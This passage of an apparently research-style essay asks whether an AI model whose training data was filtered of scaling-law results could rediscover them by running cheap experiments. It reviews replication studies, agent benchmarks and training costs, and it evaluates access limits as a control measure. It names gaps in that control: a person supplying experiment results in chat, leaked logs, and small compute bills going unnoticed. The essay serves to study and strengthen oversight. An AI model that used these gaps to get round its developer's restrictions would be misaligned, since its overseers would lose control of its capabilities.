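Hoffmann and colleagues also used methods other than the faulty fit. One of these gave 67 billion parameters for about the same budget, and they chose a size near the top of the range their methods suggested. Following the formula would have made little difference anyway. With the published constants, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.007 above the optimum, because the loss changes very little near its lowest point. This also makes the optimum hard to locate. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refitted formula is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

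Besiroglu's team found the error without training any models, which gives the argument from general statistics some support. For their replication, they read 240 data points off a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and applied standard statistical methods. One clue was the paper's range for the exponent on compute, 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. A restricted model trained on general statistics could have found the same problem if it had the chart.

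The formula is also open to revision, because treating the penalties for size and data as separate is a modelling choice. *Skaling* (2026) combines them differently and fits some sets of training runs better. In one case it explains 99.5% of the variation, compared with 95.4% for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

### Why two expert teams disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues knew plenty of statistics but were still wrong about how fast the best model size grows with compute. Their data gave an exponent of 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size (the amount of text a network processes between parameter updates). Hoffmann and colleagues got about 0.5.

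Porian and colleagues found out why by imitating the older experiment and correcting it in stages, using more than 900 training runs. At each stage they calculated the exponent and the best model size for Chinchilla's budget.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best size for Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 787 billion |
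| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The output layer turns a network's internal calculations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted compute. The omission hardly matters in a large network, but in the smallest ones the layer accounts for roughly 90% of the parameters that should have been counted. Because the error shrinks as models grow, it changes the slope of the fitted line.

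Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models needed so little data that their best training length could be shorter than the warmup. They had to train for longer than that to finish it, so the best model size for a small compute budget looked smaller than it was, and the best amount of data looked larger. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

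The last correction was to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Small models had been trained on batches so large that their parameters were updated only a few hundred times. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a setting that controls how the optimizer smooths out noise.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the other team's different answer to its learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues found that matching the schedule to the length of each run lowers the loss but barely changes the best split, and their final set-up reached an exponent of 0.497 without learning-rate decay. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore had the right answer but were mostly wrong about why the other team's differed.

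*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally which counting errors matter. The parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ from those given by a standard formula by up to 15.2%, yet refitting with the formula's counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but not its trend. Adding a fixed number to every count distorted the fit much more. Shifting the counts by up to about 40 million in either direction moved the fitted α from 0.20 to 0.48, because 40 million is a lot for the smallest models and almost nothing for the largest. Leaving out the output layer is a similar error.

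A statistician who had only Kaplan and colleagues' measurements could not have deduced these corrections, because they depend on how networks are built and trained. Porian and colleagues found that the mistakes partly cancelled out, so the results didn't look suspicious. Poor training made the loss too high and leaving out the output layer made the compute look too low, so the curve of loss against compute was almost the same as in the corrected experiment.

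In Porian and colleagues' tuned experiment, a power law with a floor predicted the loss at larger budgets well, but it predicted poorly in the other set-ups. A restricted model that tested its forecasts this way might realise that its experiments were faulty, though it would still have to find the fault.

### Systematic and arbitrary facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules, so a model can get them right without having seen them. Arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, don't follow from rules, so a model usually has to learn them from its training data.

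The argument against filtering works for systematic knowledge. The solution for the compute-optimal split is systematic, because anyone who has the formula and the budget can derive it. The constants are arbitrary for a model that has only its filtered corpus, but anyone with enough computing power can measure them again, which is not true of the lunch.

A model that knows general statistics could work out the correct constants by experiment, but not the published ones. The published β of 0.28 resulted from rounding and a fitting program that stopped early. A model that repeated the experiment properly would get a value closer to 0.37. If a restricted model gives 0.28 and 410.7 when asked for the data constants, it has almost certainly seen them in its training data. Asking for the published constants is therefore a good way to detect leaks, but it reveals little about whether a model could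 work out a scaling law.

A model that hasn't seen the constants may still give an answer. Kalai and Vempala prove that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must invent arbitrary facts at a rate at least close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Later training can reduce the problem by making the model less well calibrated. Without such training, a restricted model asked for a scaling exponent might well make up a plausible number and state it confidently.

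Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries don't fit into either category, because they often begin as plausible guesses. They describe a frontier of statements that the training data makes more likely but doesn't settle. If a model's guesses on this frontier are true half the time, it should make about one discovery for every false statement. They found that models trained on more facts that appear only once made more discoveries in materials science and genetics. For a restricted model, the guess that scaling follows a power law with a floor is probably on this frontier, since learning curves in other subjects have that shape. A false guess does little harm if the model can test it, but reading it isn't enough to tell it from a true one.

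Cagnetta and colleagues also show that a fact can move from one category to the other. Before their work, people had to measure the data exponent by training networks on different amounts of text. For two corpora, they can now calculate it from statistics of the text, although one of those statistics still came from trained models.

### What a model could guess without measuring

Hoffmann and colleagues mention the exponents that theory would predict. For simple two-layer networks, the size penalty should fall as 1/N^0.5. Standard results on optimisation suggest that the data penalty can fall as 1/D^0.5 but no faster. A restricted model that is good at mathematics and knows enough about neural networks to set up the problem might therefore start with 0.5 for both exponents.

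Both guesses are too high, but they still lead to the right growth rule. The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.5 whenever the two exponents are equal. Parameters and data should then grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found by experiment. Porian and colleagues cite two theoretical studies of simplified networks that reach the same exponent. A developer would have done better here with general mathematics than with Kaplan and colleagues' measurements.

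The ratio of tokens to parameters is much harder to guess. If both exponents are 0.5, the ratio is (B/A)², and theory provides neither A nor B. A model with no information about them might set them equal, which gives one token per parameter. For Chinchilla's budget, that means 313 billion parameters and 313 billion tokens, close to Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

The replication's constants imply that the best split could reach the same loss as this guess with about half the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' published rule would do worse. It recommends about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens for this budget, and the best split could match that with less than a sixth of the compute. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from runs with at most 16 billion parameters. The second comparison is especially uncertain because the formula fits poorly when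 a model has very few tokens per parameter. Still, the figures suggest that a developer who already has the growth rule would gain roughly as much from the measured ratio as from doubling their compute.

The wrong exponents would matter more for deciding whether to train a larger model. Exponents of 0.5 imply that using 100 times the compute removes 68% of the avoidable loss, while the replication's exponents imply 56%. An AI system that relied on theory would therefore expect too much from a larger successor. It also couldn't convert either percentage into an actual loss without values for A, B and E, which it would have to get by training some networks and measuring how well they predict text.

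## Whether a model without the results could find them by experiment

To measure a scaling law by experiment, a restricted model would need the idea of looking for one, a program that trains small language models, and processors it is allowed to use. Filtering affects the idea and the program, but the developer controls access to the processors regardless of what the training data contained.

Thinking to look for a scaling law is probably the easiest part. A model that has read about learning curves in factories has good reason to plot a network's loss against its size. But it could look for a law where none exists. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers agents that learn to play Craftax, a survival game. The fitted curves predicted larger runs accurately, but the best result for each amount of compute did not follow a single power law throughout training,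 and the paper argues against expecting scaling laws in every such environment. Power laws are much easier to find in language-model pretraining, where they hold over many orders of magnitude.

### What the measurement costs

In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small scaling study made with nanochat, his chatbot project. The nanochat documentation describes a script that trains a network for each combination of seven depths (8 to 20 layers) and four compute budgets (10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations), 28 runs in all. This is Hoffmann and colleagues' second method on a smaller scale. Wang's *Nanochat* describes a slightly smaller grid with six depths.

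Blockchain.News' *Nanochat Miniseries v1* (2026) summarises Karpathy's results. The best model size and the best amount of data both grew as roughly the 0.5 power of compute, in agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues. The best ratio was 8 tokens per parameter, though the documentation now gives 10.5. Karpathy also trained a series of models with 10 to 20 layers, for about $100 in four hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Kostov (2026), in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)*, quotes Karpathy's reason for building a series instead of one model, which is that it gives a developer confidence that the money for "the big run" will be well spent.

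The $100 covered the series, but the grid costs more. The project's log of past runs, also on nanochat's documentation site, lists a run that used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations and took 3.04 hours. The *nanochat* README gives a price of $48 for about two hours on the same kind of machine. The table uses that run and that price to estimate what other runs would cost.

| Work | Operations | Time on eight H100s | Price |
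|---|---|---|---|
| One run at nanochat's smallest budget | 10¹⁸ | 4 minutes | $2 |
| One run at nanochat's largest budget | 10¹⁹ | 42 minutes | $17 |
| The whole grid of 28 runs | 1.25 × 10²⁰ | 9 hours | $210 |
| One run at the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' grid | 3 × 10²¹ | 9 days | $5,100 |
| Training Chinchilla | 5.88 × 10²³ | 4.7 years | $1 million |

The estimates assume that every run uses the processors equally efficiently. Small networks usually use them less efficiently, so the grid probably costs somewhat more than $210. That is still far less than the published studies cost. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, some with budgets 300 times nanochat's largest, and Porian and colleagues needed more than 900 runs to explain why the earlier teams disagreed. Training is also getting cheaper. According to the README, a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000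 to train in 2019 and now costs $48.

Results from a cheaper experiment have to be extrapolated further. Chinchilla's compute budget was 59,000 times nanochat's largest. Over that range, an exponent for model size that was too high by 0.03 would make the recommended model about 1.4 times too large, which does little harm because the loss changes slowly near its lowest point. An error as large as Kaplan and colleagues' (0.73 instead of 0.50) would make the model about 12 times too large. A $210 experiment could therefore give a useful answer or a very misleading one, depending on how well the experimenter sets up the runs.

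### What the program already contains

The $210 figure also depends on the experimenter having nanochat, which contains a lot of machine-learning knowledge. The user sets the model's depth, and nanochat works out almost every other setting. It scales the batch size as the 0.383 power of the number of training tokens, a rule from a published paper, and the learning rate as the square root of the batch size. A model without this knowledge would have to find good settings itself. Porian and colleagues showed that an unsuitable warmup and a poorly tuned optimizer distorted the measured line.

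Even the ratio of 10.5 tokens per parameter depends on which parameters are counted. Wang notes that at least 55% of the parameters in nanochat's 24-layer model are in lookup tables that add almost no computation. The project leaves these out of the ratio. If it included them, the same amount of training would be fewer than 5 tokens per parameter.

The nanochat code contains the ratio, so a developer who gave a restricted model the whole project would also be giving it the answer. If the developer gave it nothing, the model would first have to invent how to train neural networks. General mathematics would help, because the basic procedure (calculate how the error changes with each parameter, then adjust them all slightly) is ordinary calculus. It would help less with the transformer and the optimizers that train it well, which took many researchers years to develop.

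The hardest case to judge is between these, when a model has a working training program but no recommended settings. This could easily happen by accident, for example if a company that uses a restricted model as a programmer asks it to speed up or debug a training program.

### AI agents that buy their own results

The evaluation group METR included a scaling-law task in RE-Bench, its 2024 set of AI research tasks. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of the same kind of work, with 30 tasks made from records of real training experiments. Each task has a catalogue of small runs and a hidden set of larger ones. The agent, a language model that can write and run programs, must submit a formula that predicts the larger runs.

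In one version of each task, the agent receives the results of all the small runs at the start. In the other, it sees only each run's settings and the amount it will be charged for the result, usually the number of operations the run used. It requests results in batches, revises its formula and decides when to stop. Each request reveals a recorded result, so no training takes place.

Meng and colleagues scored the formulas with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as guessing the average of the hidden results every time, and negative for worse ones. They tested eight systems, and the median scores of five are given here.

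| System | R² when given all results | R² when buying results | Median share of the full price spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.51 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.26 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 18% |

The agents performed almost equally when they were given all the results. When they had to buy results, their performance differed more, and the share of runs that scored zero or below, or produced no usable formula, rose from 11.4% to 31.7%. Agents that happened to buy the entire catalogue did about as well as agents that had received it free, so the difficulty lay in choosing what to buy.

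The AI models mostly bought cheap runs. In one task, which covered 22 kinds of image model, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought eight results for each of four cheap kinds and only two small-scale results for each of 14 others. It then assumed that one exponent applied to all 22. Its R² was −10.8, and the 14 kinds with only two results accounted for 96% of the error. A few larger runs would have tested the assumption. Meng and colleagues also tried simple buying rules with a fixed formula. At 2% of the full price, a rule that bought the cheapest runs of every kind had a median R² of −1.46, while one that sampled each kind's whole price range scored about zero.

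These scores probably understate how well the agents would do on an ordinary scaling law, because Meng and colleagues kept only tasks that a standard power law fitted badly. But they probably overstate how well a restricted model would do. Nothing suggests that anyone had filtered machine learning out of the eight systems' training data, which almost certainly included Kaplan's and Hoffmann's papers and a good deal of advice on how to fit such curves. The scores therefore don't show how a model trained without that material would do.

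This evidence suggests that a filtered model would struggle to choose informative experiments, because that skill is part of the method of measurement, which a filter removes better than other scaling-law knowledge. But agents that had read about scaling laws often chose badly too, so it is hard to say how much the reading helped them.

### Laws that a model cannot look up in its memory

Several benchmarks are designed to separate discovery from recall by using laws that no model could have memorised. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 familiar laws of physics, for instance by changing an exponent or replacing an addition with a multiplication. The resulting 108 false laws each appear in three settings of increasing complexity. An agent chooses the inputs of an experiment, such as two masses and the distance between them, and tries to work out the law from the results.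 An agent that relied on memory would give the textbook law, which would be incorrect.

GPT-5, the best model tested, found the right form for 90% of the mildly altered laws in the simplest setting and 40% of the heavily altered laws inside a complex system. The scoring ignored the values of physical constants, so the benchmark tests something like finding the shape of a scaling curve but not its numbers. Small amounts of noise in the results sharply reduced accuracy. Measured losses are noisy too, so GPT-5's 90% is a generous estimate of how well it would do with real training runs.

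In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail at such tasks, using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its most common mistake on NewtonBench was to make claims that its own data didn't support. In about a quarter of the failures, it noticed conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. The researchers then added a program that made the agent record its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and the directions it hadn't explored. With the same number of experiments, this raised accuracy on NewtonBench by as much as a fifth compared with the best alternative. A developer who relies on a restricted model being a poor scientist should expect that protection to shrink, since outsiders can improve the model without retraining it.

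SCILAWS-BENCH is probably the most relevant of these benchmarks because it includes a check of what the models remembered. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In the first test, 14 models had to write down the best published formula for each problem, given only a description of its variables. All 14 succeeded on 11 problems, and none succeeded on 46.

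The researchers then added new terms to the published formulas and built a simulator for each altered law. The models had to find the whole law by choosing inputs and observing noisy outputs. GPT-6 succeeded on 42% of all the problems and on 39% of the 46 whose published formula no model could recall. The average success rate across all the models was only 12–13%, but it hardly depended on whether they knew the published formula. Knowing it did help them find the published part of the law, which they recovered in 92% of the problems with well-remembered formulas and 61% of those with unremembered ones.

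In SCILAWS-BENCH, a capable model did nearly as well at finding a formula's altered form by experiment even if it couldn't recall the original. This suggests that a filter that removes only the scaling formulas and constants may not stop a model from finding them. It is weaker evidence about a model trained without any machine learning material, because the tested models were missing only one formula in a science they otherwise knew, and the task named the variables for them.

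*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that interactive physics benchmarks usually supply the relevant variables and so leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. Identifying the variables is a large part of discovering scaling laws. A training program has dozens of settings, and an experimenter could spend a long time comparing wide networks with deep ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape matters little within broad limits, so the total number of parameters can stand in for width and depth. A restricted model would have to find that out before its measurements fell on a smooth curve.

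### Models that have never read modern science

Models trained on historical text come closer to real ignorance. Talkie's training data ends in 1930, apart from some later text that leaked in, so it should know nothing about computer programming. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and a series of similar models a standard test of Python. Each prompt included a few working programs as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem.

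The historical models did far worse than otherwise identical models trained on web text, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. The change is small, but it seems to reflect an understanding that decoding reverses encoding.

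The idea of a program was new to talkie. A restricted model would start from a much better position, because its developer would keep material about programming in the training data. It would have to learn only what one kind of program is for and how its settings interact.

GPT-1900, from a project called Machina Mirabilis, is a more direct attempt at rediscovery. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version, the model has 3.29 billion parameters and was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its makers trained it further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. These included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and radioactive decay, both of which helped lead to quantum theory. The page reports a physics score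 of 0.58 without explaining the scale, and mentions that a later version does better.

The score would be hard to interpret even with a scale. Rewards for good physics reasoning can pass on hints about the answer, because whoever designs them knows modern physics. The model also receives the crucial observations already picked out, whereas physicists in 1900 had to notice which of many odd results mattered.

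Both models are also very small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, GPT-1900's first stage of training took less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and talkie's took about a thirtieth, so their failures are weak evidence of what a restricted model built with a 2026 budget could do.

### Finding a power law and finding relativity

Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy has argued that language models cannot make that kind of leap from observations to a new principle that explains them. If Zahavy is right, and if discovering scaling laws requires such a leap, filtering would be much safer than its critics think.

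Some evidence suggests that models are better at recalling scientific revolutions than at recognising them from their content. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing concepts. One pair compared Einstein's relativity with Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when the text used the usual names and in 48% when the names were disguised, where chance was 50%. Accuracy on the relativity pair stayed at 100%, because relativity's formula is recognisable under any names.

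The fall from 87% to 48% is limited evidence that models were remembering rather than reasoning. There were only five pairs, and the researchers had invented two of them. No model could have read about the invented pairs, yet accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25%, so the disguise must have made the task harder in some way unrelated to memory. On the three historical pairs alone, accuracy fell from 89% to 64%.

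Results from 2026 count against Zahavy's argument in its general form. Besides the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that frontier models helped construct a solution that becomes infinite in finite time for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Neither result was in the models' training data. Mathematicians had already posed both questions, though, so a defender of Zahavy could reply that the models found answers within an existing framework rather than creating a new one.

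Uzunoglu and colleagues' own experiments were more systematic and linked discovery to facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counted exact matches with results newer than the models' knowledge. Their theory also gives an upper limit on how much of a well-calibrated model's output can be both new and true. If one-off facts make up 10% of the training statements and the model's best guesses are true half the time, that limit is about 5%.

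A model might make good guesses from a few stray facts about training runs that a filter missed. But one-off facts from one science helped in another only when the training data also included some material from the new field, and a thorough filter would remove that material. Neither point applies to a model that can run experiments, because it can test a hundred poor guesses and keep the one that works.

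Scaling laws are also much easier to discover than relativity. Einstein had to give up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone, which he could not test by changing a setting on any instrument of his day. The quantities in a scaling law are settings in the training program, and the program prints the loss at the end of every run. An experimenter can fit a familiar kind of curve, train a slightly larger network and see within an hour whether the prediction was right. Even a half-correct law is useful. Developers used Kaplan and colleagues' flawed law for two years, and it was still right that larger models would predict better.

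The appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reviews eight episodes in which particle physicists formed a new concept, and finds that a method based on measurement could account for only two. In four of the others, theory came first. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark because it would make certain unwanted reactions cancel out, and experiments confirmed it later. Scaling laws were measured first and theory still doesn't fully explain them, so they are the kind of discovery a patient experimenter can make without great insight.

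### What limits on access add to filtering

If a model is most likely to recover the scaling laws by experiment, a developer can do more to prevent this by controlling what the model can access than by improving the filter.

A limit on compute would have to be very low to prevent a restricted model from finding the results by experiment. Meng and colleagues' agents worked on a machine with two ordinary processor cores for up to an hour. If such a machine performs 100 billion operations per second, a single run at nanochat's smallest budget would take 116 days, and the whole grid about 39 years. But in one hour it could train 20 networks of around 100,000 parameters on 30 million tokens each, which is within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. From these networks, a restricted model could learn that loss falls smoothly with size, and perhaps that the curve has a floor. They would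 be a poor guide to the best ratio for a large model, because counting and tuning errors distort results most in the smallest networks.

So refusing a model access to specialised processors keeps it from finding the constants and the ratio, but does much less to keep it from finding the general facts. People can also check that this limit is being kept, because nine hours on eight H100s leaves a record and a $210 bill, although a laboratory that spends millions a day on computing could easily overlook a bill that small.

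Developers need to protect past results as carefully as processors. When Meng and colleagues' agents had to buy results instead of being given them, their squared prediction error rose by a factor of between 1.5 and 4.7, depending on the system. A restricted model that can read its developer's logs of old training runs is in the easier position of being given results. Access to web search and internal documents is an even greater risk, because filtered models can use what they read in a prompt almost as well as unfiltered ones.

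Taking away a model's ability to run code would limit it less than one might expect. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 found 76% of the altered laws without a code interpreter, as long as it could request experiments. Adding an interpreter raised GPT-4.1's score from 6% to 19% but slightly lowered that of o4-mini, a stronger model. Zheng and colleagues think the interpreter led stronger models to stop exploring and refine a wrong formula. Access to experimental data matters most, and a person could supply that data in an ordinary chat by running the experiments the model suggests and pasting in the losses.

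### An experiment that could settle the question

Tests so far have used either capable models trained on the scaling literature or models that lacked this training but were too small to do research. A decisive test needs two capable models that differ only in whether their training data included machine learning. Training the pair would be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters for less than half a million dollars, but models of that size could hardly run a research project. Shilov and colleagues' masking method might lower the cost if it works at the necessary scale, because a single training run produces both a model with the knowledge and one without it.

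Both models would receive the same bare training program, with neutral names for its settings and no recommended values. The researchers should alter the data or the network design so that the best ratio is far from 20 tokens per parameter, which would expose a model that relied on memory, as in NewtonBench. Each model would have a budget about equal to that of nanochat's grid and would have to forecast the loss and the best settings for a run 100 times larger than the largest in that grid. The researchers would do that run themselves, which would cost about $1,700 at nanochat's prices.

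The researchers should vary the instructions. In one version, they would ask for a formula and name the variables. In another, they would ask only for the best model that could be trained on a large budget, and see whether the restricted model started with small runs. A third version would supply logs from someone else's experiments, to test whether the model could interpret runs it didn't have to choose.

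Three attempts at each version would be too few, because when Meng and colleagues' agents repeated a task three times, R² changed sign between attempts on 20% to 47% of tasks, depending on the system. Twenty attempts by both models at all three versions would cost at most about $25,000 in computing. Replaying recorded runs would cost far less and would be a sensible pilot, though the models could then choose only from experiments already recorded.

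The most useful thing to measure would be how much more compute the restricted model needs to forecast as well as the other model. If it needs twice as much, the extra compute costs about $200, and filtering barely hinders a model with access to processors. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the extra compute costs about $200,000 and would take a machine with eight H100s a year of continuous running, which a developer would have a good chance of noticing.
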